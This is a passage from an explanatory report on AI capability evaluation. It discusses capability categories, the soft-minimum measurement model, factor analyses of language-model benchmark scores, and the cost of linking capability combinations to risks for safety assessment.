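| Social cognition | Theory of mind; emotion perception and empathy | 42% |
| Object permanence | Object permanence | 36% |

The method does not require a cut at 0.5. The same cut would probably have merged the most closely correlated of ADeLe's scales, which Zhou and colleagues kept separate. The two teams had different aims. ADeLe's 18 scales describe the demands of a question, while the eight groups are the capabilities that Prunty and colleagues thought they could estimate for a system.

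Merging also changes the ratings. A group's demand is the average of its members' demands, so a question that requires planning at level 4 and none of the other three capabilities in its group gets a 1. A safety assessor using the group ratings to find hard planning problems would miss it. No question in the final battery reached level 5 on any group, and few reached level 4. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks they used, but averaging over raters and capabilities probably also lowered some high ratings.

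### What the correlations say about the questions

Suppose a school sets all its history questions in French. If a pupil fails, no analysis of the marks can show whether the pupil does not know the history or does not understand French. History and French are still different abilities, and a few history questions in the pupil's own language would separate them.

The clustering has the same limitation, because it used only the demand ratings and not the systems' answers. It therefore could not show that two capabilities are the same in any AI system. Prunty and colleagues say that the correlations need not reflect any similarity between the concepts. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that the combinations of demands missing from ADeLe seem to be rare in that battery rather than impossible. Some of the correlation may also come from the raters, if a model tends to give high scores on every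 demand to questions it has difficulty answering.

Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, worked out exactly when a test can separate skills. They assume that a person either has a skill or lacks it, and that, apart from lucky guesses and slips, people answer a question correctly only when they have every skill it requires. Suppose a test has two questions, one requiring skill A and the other requiring both A and B. Someone without A should fail both questions even if they have B, so we can't tell from the test whether they have B.

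Adding a question that requires both B and C helps only a little. Three skills give eight possible combinations, but this test separates them into only five groups. It cannot tell apart people who have only B, only C, or none of the three skills. Zhang and colleagues show that a test needs at least one question devoted solely to each skill to separate all eight combinations, but they add that writing such a test is often infeasible.

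It was infeasible here too, since virtually every question in the battery requires language. Prunty and colleagues divide each demand into levels, which gives more information than a yes or no for each skill. A system that does well when planning demands are low and badly when they are high, with the other demands unchanged, probably has a planning problem. But this inference works only if the levels vary independently, and the language level hardly varies, with 97% of the questions at level 1 or 2.

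A varied battery of tasks can help identify which capability an agent lacks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) gives an example from animal cognition, in which an agent in a virtual arena sees a reward disappear behind one of three walls. To get it, the agent must understand that the reward still exists (object permanence), remember which wall hides it and find a way around. If the agent fails, any of these three abilities could be missing. If it succeeds at other tasks that require difficult navigation and at others that require memory, it probably lacks object permanence.

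### How many combinations a battery can cover

A demand profile is the list of levels that a question requires, one for each category. Six levels and *K* categories give 6^*K* possible profiles. After removing 41 questions with invalid ratings, Prunty and colleagues had 19,535 questions to cover these profiles.

| Categories | Possible demand profiles | What 19,535 questions could cover |
|---|---|---|
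| 4 | 1,296 | Every profile, about 15 times each |
| 8 | 1,679,616 | At most 1.2% of the profiles |
| 18 | About 10¹⁴ | At most one profile in 5 billion |

John Burden makes the general point in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of test samples has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep the same coverage.

An evaluator doesn't need to cover every profile if capabilities combine in a known way, because questions that each require a single capability would then be enough. One kind of question for each level from 1 to 5 makes 20 kinds for four categories, 40 for eight and 90 for 18, which is manageable. Exponential growth becomes a problem when single-capability questions don't exist or when nobody knows how the capabilities combine. Both are true of this battery, so Prunty and colleagues had to assume a rule for combining the capabilities.

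### Averaging against the weakest link

Their measurement model, which they adapted from the one in the virtual-arena study, starts, as one of ADeLe's prediction methods did, by subtracting the demand *d* from the system's capability *c*. The result is the margin *m*:

m = c − d.

Capabilities and demands are on a logarithmic scale, where each extra level multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. Capabilities that the question does not require are left out.

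The next step combines the margins into a single number, *z*. This replaces a(θ − b) in the earlier capability formula, so the chance of success is 50% when *z* is 0.

If capabilities can compensate for one another, *z* is the average margin plus a constant α, which raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. If the weakest capability decides the result, *z* is the smallest margin plus α. Prunty and colleagues give examples of both. Careful planning can make up for a poor memory for intentions, but no amount of spatial reasoning lets someone drive a car without knowing how to operate it. They use a formula that can express either rule or something in between:

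z = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τm)).

When τ is close to 0, this gives the average margin, and as τ grows it approaches the smallest margin. They chose τ = 1, a compromise called a soft minimum.

The effect of the choice of rule depends on the length of the list. Suppose a question requires every capability, and a system exceeds the demand by two levels on all but one, where it falls two levels short. With α = 0, the predicted chances of success are as follows.

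| Categories | Average | Soft minimum (τ = 1) | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 34% | 12% |
| 8 | 82% | 49% | 12% |
| 18 | 86% | 65% | 12% |

Under the soft minimum, the prediction for a system with the same weakness changes from likely failure to likely success as the list grows from four categories to 18. The formula averages over all the required capabilities, so each additional strength dilutes the weakness. An evaluator who lengthens the list should therefore also raise τ, or the predicted chance of success will rise for no good reason.

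### Twenty simulated agents

Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 invented agents. They gave each agent eight known capability levels, used the formula to simulate its answers to the whole battery, and then tried to recover the levels from the answers alone. They measured success by the correlation between true and recovered levels across the 20 agents.

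They used this test to choose τ. With plain averaging, the three capabilities that nearly every question requires were the hardest to recover, with correlations of 0.61 for information integration, 0.67 for language and 0.73 for semantic memory. At τ = 1 these rose to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.92, while instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76. At τ = 2 the mean correlation over all eight capabilities was slightly higher than at τ = 1 (0.85 against 0.84), but instrumental reasoning fell further, to 0.72. They preferred τ = 1 because its lowest correlation was higher than the lowest at any of the other four settings they tried.

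The constant α mattered more. If every agent has its own α, the evaluator can raise all eight of an agent's capabilities by one level, lower its α by one and get exactly the same predictions. The answers then show how the agent's capabilities compare with each other, but not their overall level. In the simulation, the correlation for overall level was 0.12 when each agent had its own α and 0.98 when all agents shared one. The correlation for the relative levels of the capabilities was 0.92 in both cases.

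The choice of α also determines how many of the eight estimates are really separate. Each estimate has some error, and if two errors always move together, the two estimates contain less information than they appear to. Prunty and colleagues summarise this as a number of effective dimensions. For two estimates whose errors have correlation *r*, the number is

2 / (1 + r²),

which is 2 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. For eight estimates the maximum is 8. The simulated agents had 6.7 effective dimensions with a shared α and only 2.7 with separate ones. So the same battery, the same eight categories and the same agents yielded either nearly seven separate measurements or fewer than three, depending on one modelling choice.

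The corresponding averages for the six real systems they later tested were 5.2 and 2.8. These figures describe how well the data separate the estimates, not how many capabilities a system has.

Sharing α fixes each system's overall level only relative to the others in the study, so adding or removing systems can shift all the levels. An ADeLe score does not shift in this way because it depends on one model's own results. A safety assessor therefore could not use these profiles to set a fixed limit, such as requiring extra safeguards for any system above level 4 in planning.

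### What the simulation leaves open

Prunty and colleagues use the same formula to generate the simulated agents' successes and failures and to recover their capabilities. They acknowledge that this tests only whether the method is consistent with itself, and they leave the question of whether real tasks follow the soft minimum to future work. They chose τ = 1 because it made capabilities easier to recover, so the choice is not evidence that real failures work that way. The simulation also assumes that the demand ratings are correct, so it cannot show whether a rubric measures the wrong thing.

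The invented agents were also less uneven than real systems. Their capabilities ranged from 1.1 to 4.6, whereas the estimates for the six real systems range from −0.5 to 6.3. Of those 48 estimates, 18 lie outside the simulated range.

Choosing the wrong rule can bias estimates of people's skills. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) analysed what happens when the weakest skill decides the result but the evaluator assumes that strong skills make up for weak ones. For example, solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x takes both fractions and equations, so a pupil who is excellent at equations but weak at fractions fails such problems. Under the compensatory formula, skill at equations should make up for the weakness in fractions. When it doesn't, the formula lowers the estimate of the pupil's skill at equations. The paper also found that the formula slightly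 overestimates the skills of people who are about average in both.

AI systems often have this kind of uneven profile, and the soft minimum still lets strong abilities partly compensate for weak ones. If systems often fail tasks because one ability is weak, however strong the others are, the soft minimum may underestimate their strongest abilities. That error would be dangerous where someone can supply the missing ability from outside. For instance, Prunty and colleagues note that a program that tracks the background situation can effectively give a model object permanence.

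*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real answers. It tested 11 openly available language models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 formal planning problems, and compared formulas by how well each predicted answers that had not been used to fit it. A formula with a single planning ability was right 84.7% of the time. A formula with two abilities did no better when strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, but it was right 86.1% of the time when both abilities had to be sufficient. This last formula is the paper's version of the weakest-link rule. It multiplies the chances of success on the two abilities, so chances of 90% and 20% give 18%.

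This result supports the weakest-link formula less than it seems to, because the compensating formula could hardly do better than the single-ability version. The compensating formula adds a system's two abilities and subtracts one difficulty, and the sum of two unknown numbers is just one unknown number. A fairer comparison would use a formula that lets some problems depend more on one ability and others on the other. The result is better evidence that planning has two parts than that neither part can compensate for the other.

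Huang and colleagues call the two parts operational reasoning (working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change) and structural enumeration (working out which situations could ever be reached). Larger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, were better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration.

They also tested the division by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable situations, which raised its accuracy on questions about reachability from 57% to 70%. Across all the tasks, this help raised the model's estimated level of structural enumeration, although one type of enumeration question did not improve. It had no clear effect on operational reasoning. Changing one ability while the other stays the same is stronger evidence that the two are separate than any correlation between ratings.

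Prunty and colleagues merged planning with three other capabilities, while Huang and colleagues split it in two. The findings are compatible, because the first test battery was a broad mixture and the second consisted of eight kinds of planning problem. But the merged score could rise with each larger model while one part of planning did not improve, which an assessor of autonomous agents would need to know.

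### Profiles of six systems

Prunty and colleagues profiled three systems from Google and three from OpenAI. All were well behind the best available by the end of 2026, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current AI. A difference of one unit corresponds to one demand level.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-5-nano | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
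|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 73% | 68% | 62% | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Semantic memory | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Social cognition | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Language | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Information integration and control | 4.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Episodic memory | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
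| Instrumental reasoning | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Object permanence | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The systems differ most clearly in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost two levels ahead of the next system. Five of the six are nearly equal on semantic memory. A single average would show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the strongest system, but not that much of its lead over Gemini 3 Flash comes from planning.

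Prunty and colleagues also conclude that current systems are strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects. This conclusion is less secure because it compares different rows. They acknowledge that level 4 on one capability is not equivalent to level 4 on another, so a low row may partly reflect a rubric with easier levels. The raw scores are much closer together. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that require semantic memory and 57% of those that require instrumental reasoning, and most questions require both. The gap of more than four levels between the estimates for these two capabilities therefore depends heavily on the ratings and on the rule for combining margins.

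Some individual results are also odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest questions correctly but has by far the highest score for object permanence, and the small GPT-5-nano scores almost two levels higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on episodic memory. These may be real strengths, or they may be artefacts of a battery of text questions, only about a third of which require object permanence. Such results are worth testing with tasks written for the one capability in question before anyone relies on them.

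### Workers chose from the longer list

To find out which capabilities matter at work, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. They received 539 responses and kept the 410 that passed checks for care and understanding. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving or building rapport. For each of those five, they imagined equipping a robot helper, chose the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

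The workers chose from the original 18 capabilities. The two the raters could not agree on received about 7% of the points, which the analysis had to leave out. Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory received the most points. Few workers chose metacognition, spatial reasoning or object permanence, perhaps because people use these abilities without noticing them.

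To match the workers' 16 remaining capabilities with the systems' eight scores, Prunty and colleagues gave each capability the score of its group. Suppose one worker gives 40 points to working memory and none to metacognition, and another does the reverse. Both capabilities are in the information integration group, so every system gets the same suitability score for both workers. The second worker may need a system that recognises when a task is beyond its abilities, but the eight scores don't show which systems can do this.

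Asking people about 18 capabilities still takes little effort, and the extra detail could be useful later with a better battery of tests. Here it made almost no difference to the choice of system. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities, so someone who picked the system with the highest benchmark score would have made the same choice. The order changed mainly among the four weaker systems and in social activities. For example, GPT-4o-mini was fifth of the six in overall accuracy but third for building rapport.

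The suitability scores also show only how systems compare, not whether any of them is good enough, because the workers said how important each capability was to an activity, not what level the activity requires. A system could come first for problem solving and still fail at most of the problems. Predicting that would require rating real work tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions. Prunty and colleagues considered this impractical for most jobs because it would take too much of employees' time and few suitable collections of tasks exist.

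## How many dimensions the scores of language models show

Prunty and colleagues merged categories because the questions in their battery tended to require them together. Evaluators can also apply factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, to models' scores to estimate how many separate abilities are needed to explain why some models do better than others. Most researchers who have done this with language models find that one factor accounts for most of the differences. If they are right, a profile of 10 or 18 capabilities may add little information to a single overall score.

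### Four tests that correlate at 0.7

Suppose many models take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. The analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The next step, as in Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking of models, is to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is

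¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.7) = 3.1.

The 4 is the sum of the tests' own variances, and the 12 comes from counting each of the six pairs twice. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component and its variance the first eigenvalue. The first component accounts for 3.1/4 = 77.5% of the total variance. The other three components, uncorrelated with the first and with one another, each have an eigenvalue of 0.3 and account for 7.5%.

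Factor analysis in the strict sense also assumes that each score is due partly to shared abilities and partly to something peculiar to the test, such as an odd answer format. In the example, one factor fits perfectly if each test's correlation with it, called the test's "loading", is √0.7, or about 0.84, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. The factor explains 70% of the variance, compared with 77.5% for the principal component, which also includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. Percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable for this reason.

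With either method, 70% or 80% means little more than an average correlation of about 0.7 or 0.8 between the tests, and different patterns of correlation can produce the same average. Suppose that two of the four tests are in mathematics and two in reading, and that tests of the same subject correlate at 0.9 and tests of different subjects at 0.6. The average of the six correlations is still 0.7, and the first eigenvalue is still 3.1. But the second eigenvalue is now 0.7, or 17.5% of the variance, and its component measures how much better a model is at mathematics than at reading.

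The analyst can also describe these scores as showing two equally important skills instead of one dominant factor. Rotating the first two components by 45 degrees produces a mathematics factor and a reading factor, which each explain 47.5% of the variance and together reproduce the scores exactly as well as the original two components.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

Four tests always yield four components, so the analyst needs a rule for discarding some. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component below that carries less variance than a single test. In the mathematics and reading example, it keeps only one component and loses the difference between the subjects. Another rule adds components until together they account for a chosen share of the variance, and with a target of 85% it keeps two.

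Parallel analysis, which John Horn of CHC theory proposed in 1965, guards against mistaking noise for an ability. In a small sample, even unrelated tests will correlate a little, so noise can produce eigenvalues above 1. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those of their random counterparts. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which examines creativity tests taken by 83 models, reports a first eigenvalue of 4.89. In 95% of 1,000 random tables, the first eigenvalue was no higher than 1.53. In its usual form, though, parallel analysis would also keep only one component in the mathematics and reading example, however many models took the tests.

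Other methods balance how well the factors reproduce the correlations against the number of factors. The Hull method does this across a series of solutions with increasing numbers of factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which tests belong to which factor, then checks how well that model fits the data.

### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. The Hull method suggested three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Larger models tended to be better at all three. However, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). These two differences would partly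 cancel out in a single overall score.

The data covered barely more models than tasks, and the three factors fitted them poorly by the usual standards. The factors' names are also open to question. The task most closely related to the "reasoning" factor was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while two deductive reasoning tasks were only weakly related to that factor.

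Analyses of larger samples found a general factor. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) used scores for 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and attributed 85% of the variance to one factor. Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a more careful analysis in 2024, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). They removed redundant models, reducing the sample from 3,862 to 591, and tried to fit separate factors based on CHC theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. No version with these factors separate fitted the data acceptably. The version that did fit had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

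Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for components of benchmark scores that would predict performance on other tests. Across 77 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in standard benchmarks. The first, which accounted for nearly 80%, was close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of agents. They caution that this kind of analysis "depends heavily on the set of models and benchmarks chosen".

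### One factor or eight

Later studies have found very different numbers of dimensions. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied parallel analysis to scores on ten widely used benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

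In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight factors: general language understanding, fine-grained entailment and bias, comprehension of long documents, truthful instruction-following, specialised knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. They used 44 tasks, which can reveal differences that ten benchmarks miss. But they required the factors to be uncorrelated, and a rotation under that requirement can spread a general factor over several skills, as in the mathematics and reading example. Their eight skills therefore do not rule out a strong general factor in the same scores.

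When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared almost unchanged. With six or seven factors, some skills merged, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. The eight factors are therefore stable, but some are only weakly related to the tasks. The highest loading of any task on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in that task.

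Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures directly. They used answers to individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard and preferred a "bifactor" structure, in which each answer depends on a general ability g and an ability s specific to the benchmark. This extends the earlier capability formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁g + a₂s − b))).

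Here a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly success depends on each ability, and b is again the difficulty. On answers withheld from the fitting, this structure had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the general ability alone. A structure with six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95, but it could not explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate.

The benchmark-specific abilities may not match the benchmarks' names. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. Questions on different benchmarks evidently share features, such as format, that neither a general ability nor the benchmarks' names capture.

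| Study | Year | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | 3 factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 tests | Comparing structures | General factor (65.6%) and one other |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024 | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Share of variance | 3 components (first nearly 80%) |
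| Maimon and colleagues | 2025 | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 factors |
| Kearns | 2025 | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5 factors (largest has 72% of the variance they explain) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 2026 | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 factor (75%) |
| Hardy and colleagues | 2026 | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparing structures | General factor and 6 specific ones |

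The best number of factors for prediction may differ from the number that a factor analysis supports. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but settles on three factors after a parallel analysis. In some of its prediction tests, using two factors or using more than three worked better than using three.

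### Whether the general factor is model size

Language models with more parameters tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns argues that the general factor largely reflects model size, which is a design choice and not a capability. Kearns analyzed scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, model size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor.

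Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities" model, in which a language model's size influences each of its capabilities, and the capabilities influence its scores through an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. This produced three substantial factors instead of one dominant factor. They account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance that all the factors explain together. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and improves even among small models. The second covers reasoning steps and judgements about meaning, such as recognising sarcasm. The third, found mostly in the largest models, covers tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them.

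This division is plausible, but adding size did not produce it. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Removing the effect of size from the scores also left most of the general pattern in place. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, or from 62% to 49% of the variance across the 19 tasks.

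Size alone was also a poor predictor. Kearns withheld one task at a time and used the weakest 80% of models' scores on it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the structured capabilities. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.64), so the experiment does not establish that separating size from capability improves prediction. It does suggest that the scores contain much information that size lacks.

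However, the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale because it doesn't reflect how much data went into training. Ruan and colleagues used an estimate of total computation instead. Within each family of models, it explained more than 90% of the variation in their general component. A better measure of scale might therefore account for more of the factor than Kearns found.

A general score should forecast the next model's performance reasonably well if developers only make the same kind of model larger, since that tends to raise most scores together. Other changes affect some abilities more than others. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose strongly and consistently with size, while the specific factor for following instructions did not, and depended on tuning. Tuning that improved instruction following may also have lowered the specific factor for MuSR, a test of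 reasoning about stories, though that effect was much less consistent.

### Changing the models or the tests

Among children aged 6 to 16, running speed and vocabulary will correlate strongly because older children are better at both. The correlation will be much weaker among 12-year-olds alone. Similarly, a sample that mixes old and new language models can produce a strong general factor simply because the new ones are better at everything.

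In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 93% of the variance across models from all periods. It explained 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. On a set of five benchmarks, removing the steady improvement over time lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Improvement over time therefore explains some, but not most, of the general factor in this sample.

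Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, but removing the component would produce nearly the same average without them. If five tests contribute equally to a component, removing it leaves five remainders that add up to zero, so when one is high, the others must be low on average. If the remainders also have equal variances, their average correlation must be −0.25.

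Scores in competition mathematics correlated with scores in graduate-level science, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 among the models of 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among those released over the following six months. Each group had no more than eight models, so the drop could be chance. It could also mean that two abilities developers had been improving together had begun to vary more independently.

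Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Four thousand entries therefore contain much less independent evidence than four thousand people would, and the most copied model families influence the factors most. The leaderboard also covers only open models and stopped accepting submissions in March 2025, so these results may not describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

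The choice of tests matters just as much. All six domains in *AGC-Bench* concern creativity, yet one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and still accounted for 76.8% after the analysts controlled for a measure of fluid reasoning. A factor can thus be "general" across the tests in one battery without being the same as the general factor in another. For people, Krakauer cites evidence that general factors from independently designed batteries correlate above 0.95. An evaluator would need similar evidence for language models before treating every dominant factor as the same ability.

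### From one factor to one category

The argument for a very short list is that a category is worth reporting only if it adds information about a system, and that one factor explains most of the variation in scores. On this view, a single category is enough because the others add little.

Factor analysis detects only differences between models, so it misses any ability on which all the models in the sample score alike. It therefore misses abilities tested by benchmarks that every leading model has nearly mastered, as well as abilities that every model lacks. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lacked long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. A factor analysis of models like these would give no reason to include a category for it, but a safety assessor would want to know as soon as a system acquired it.

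Individual models can also be exceptions to a correlation found across many models. If two abilities correlate at 0.9, predicting one from the other leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 0.71. An assessor is usually deciding about one system, which may be an exception because its developer trained it differently.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for exceptions using three tests adapted from neuropsychology: completing a pattern, finding tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly searching the same box again, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, but the image version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so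 the result is worth following up but does not establish a separate ability.

The search for hidden tokens gives a more direct reason to suspect one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it received the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. Someone who knew only GPT-5's general level would not have predicted that its success depended so much on the form of the input.

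A factor's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its importance for a particular decision. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, the second and third components together accounted for only about 17% of the variance, and the third mainly reflected programming. Yet they identified programming as the capability that drove performance on the agent tests, so an assessor concerned about autonomous agents would be wrong to discard the third component for explaining little of the variance.

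Psychologists have faced the same choice for a century. According to Krakauer, a general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores, and it predicts job performance and educational attainment. CHC theory still includes a level of broad abilities below *g*, because two people with the same general score may need help with different things. The share of variance reported for language models is mostly higher, so the case for a single score is stronger for them than for people. That case may weaken if developers increasingly specialise their models.

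### What a profile has to add

A longer list of abilities should predict results better than a single general factor does. In Hardy and colleagues' study, general ability alone achieved an AUROC of 0.90, so six benchmark-specific abilities could add little. Similarly, in the ADeLe results, a single difficulty rating provided most of the improvement over guessing on new benchmarks. An evaluator who proposes ten categories should therefore compare predictions from the ten-category profile with those from a plain average, not just with chance.

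Some skill profiles match human ratings less closely than a simple average of task scores does. Maimon and colleagues compared their eight skills with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, while a simple average of the task scores reached about 0.86. One task that involves combining facts from several documents reached 0.97 by itself, but choosing the best of 44 tasks after seeing the results inflates such a figure.

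Averaging the skills puts a profile at a disadvantage, because it gives weakly supported factors as much weight as well-supported ones and discards the differences between skills. Arena voters also reward some skills more than others. Maimon and colleagues found that general language understanding and specialised knowledge tracked the ratings well, while precision and graduate-level reasoning did so only weakly. Someone choosing a model to check calculations would have reason to prefer the separate scores, but dividing performance into skills did not help predict overall popularity.

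Many safety decisions concern the strongest models, and an assessor who used a single number to decide which models need the closest scrutiny could get a very different list depending on how they calculated it. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with one based on their general factor, after allowing for differences in size, tuning and who had submitted each model. The two rankings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

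A report can combine the two approaches by giving the general score first, then any category in which a system's score differs clearly from what the general score predicts. If one of the four tests that all correlate at 0.7 measures planning, a system one standard deviation above average on the general factor should score about 0.84 standard deviations above average on that test, with a typical error of 0.55. If it actually scores 2 standard deviations above average, the gap is more than twice the typical error and is worth reporting separately. A second planning test with a different format would then help show whether the system is unusually good at planning or just at the first test.

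## Linking capabilities to risks: what each added category costs

A capability profile can show that a system is unusually good at planning, but a safety assessor also needs to know what harm that makes possible. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a forum post by Tom David of the GPAI Policy Lab, proposes checking each combination of capabilities against a list of risks to see which ones it could enable. The post, which is also the source of the "15 to 50" figure, probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025. It is a quick first sketch with no worked example and no estimate of the labour involved, which depends heavily on the number of capability categories.

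### Two directions of work

An assessor can start from a risk, such as fraud, and ask which capabilities it requires, or start from a combination of capabilities, such as planning and theory of mind, and ask what harm a system with both could do. David prefers to start from capabilities because he thinks it reduces confirmation bias. Someone who starts from a risk usually has a story about how it would happen, and tends to look for capabilities that fit the story. When starting from capabilities, the assessor has to look for ways to misuse the system, as a red-teamer would.

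The worry about bias is reasonable, but whether assessors start from capabilities or from risks matters less than David suggests. If both lists are fixed, they form a table with a row for each combination of capabilities and a column for each risk, and assessors fill in the same cells either way. Starting from capabilities can reveal an unexpected risk only if assessors can add risks as they go, which David allows. Even then, a combination such as "attention, spatial reasoning and verbal expression" doesn't suggest any particular harm, and an assessor who is stuck will probably fall back on familiar risks.

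David mainly hopes the finished table will give early warning of dangerous abilities. If it shows that one of them requires three capabilities, an evaluator can watch for a model that has two and is close to the third. Testing only for the dangerous ability itself would reveal the danger only once it exists. MATS's *AI Governance* describes a project that could supply the measurements, in which Nicolas Miailhe planned a benchmark of higher-order abilities such as reasoning and theory of mind, with levels that regulators could use.

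### Counting the combinations

Each capability is either in a combination or not, so *n* capabilities give 2^*n* − 1 combinations, leaving out the empty one. Each added category therefore roughly doubles the number, which is 32,767 for 15 categories and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Judging every combination of 50 categories against each of 20 risks would take a computer about 700 years at a million judgements a second.

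An assessor could consider only pairs and triples, of which there are

n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.

The table below assumes 20 risks and 15 minutes for each judgement.

| Categories | All combinations | Pairs and triples | Hours for pairs and triples | Extra hours for one more category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 165 | 825 | 275 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 560 | 2,800 | 600 |
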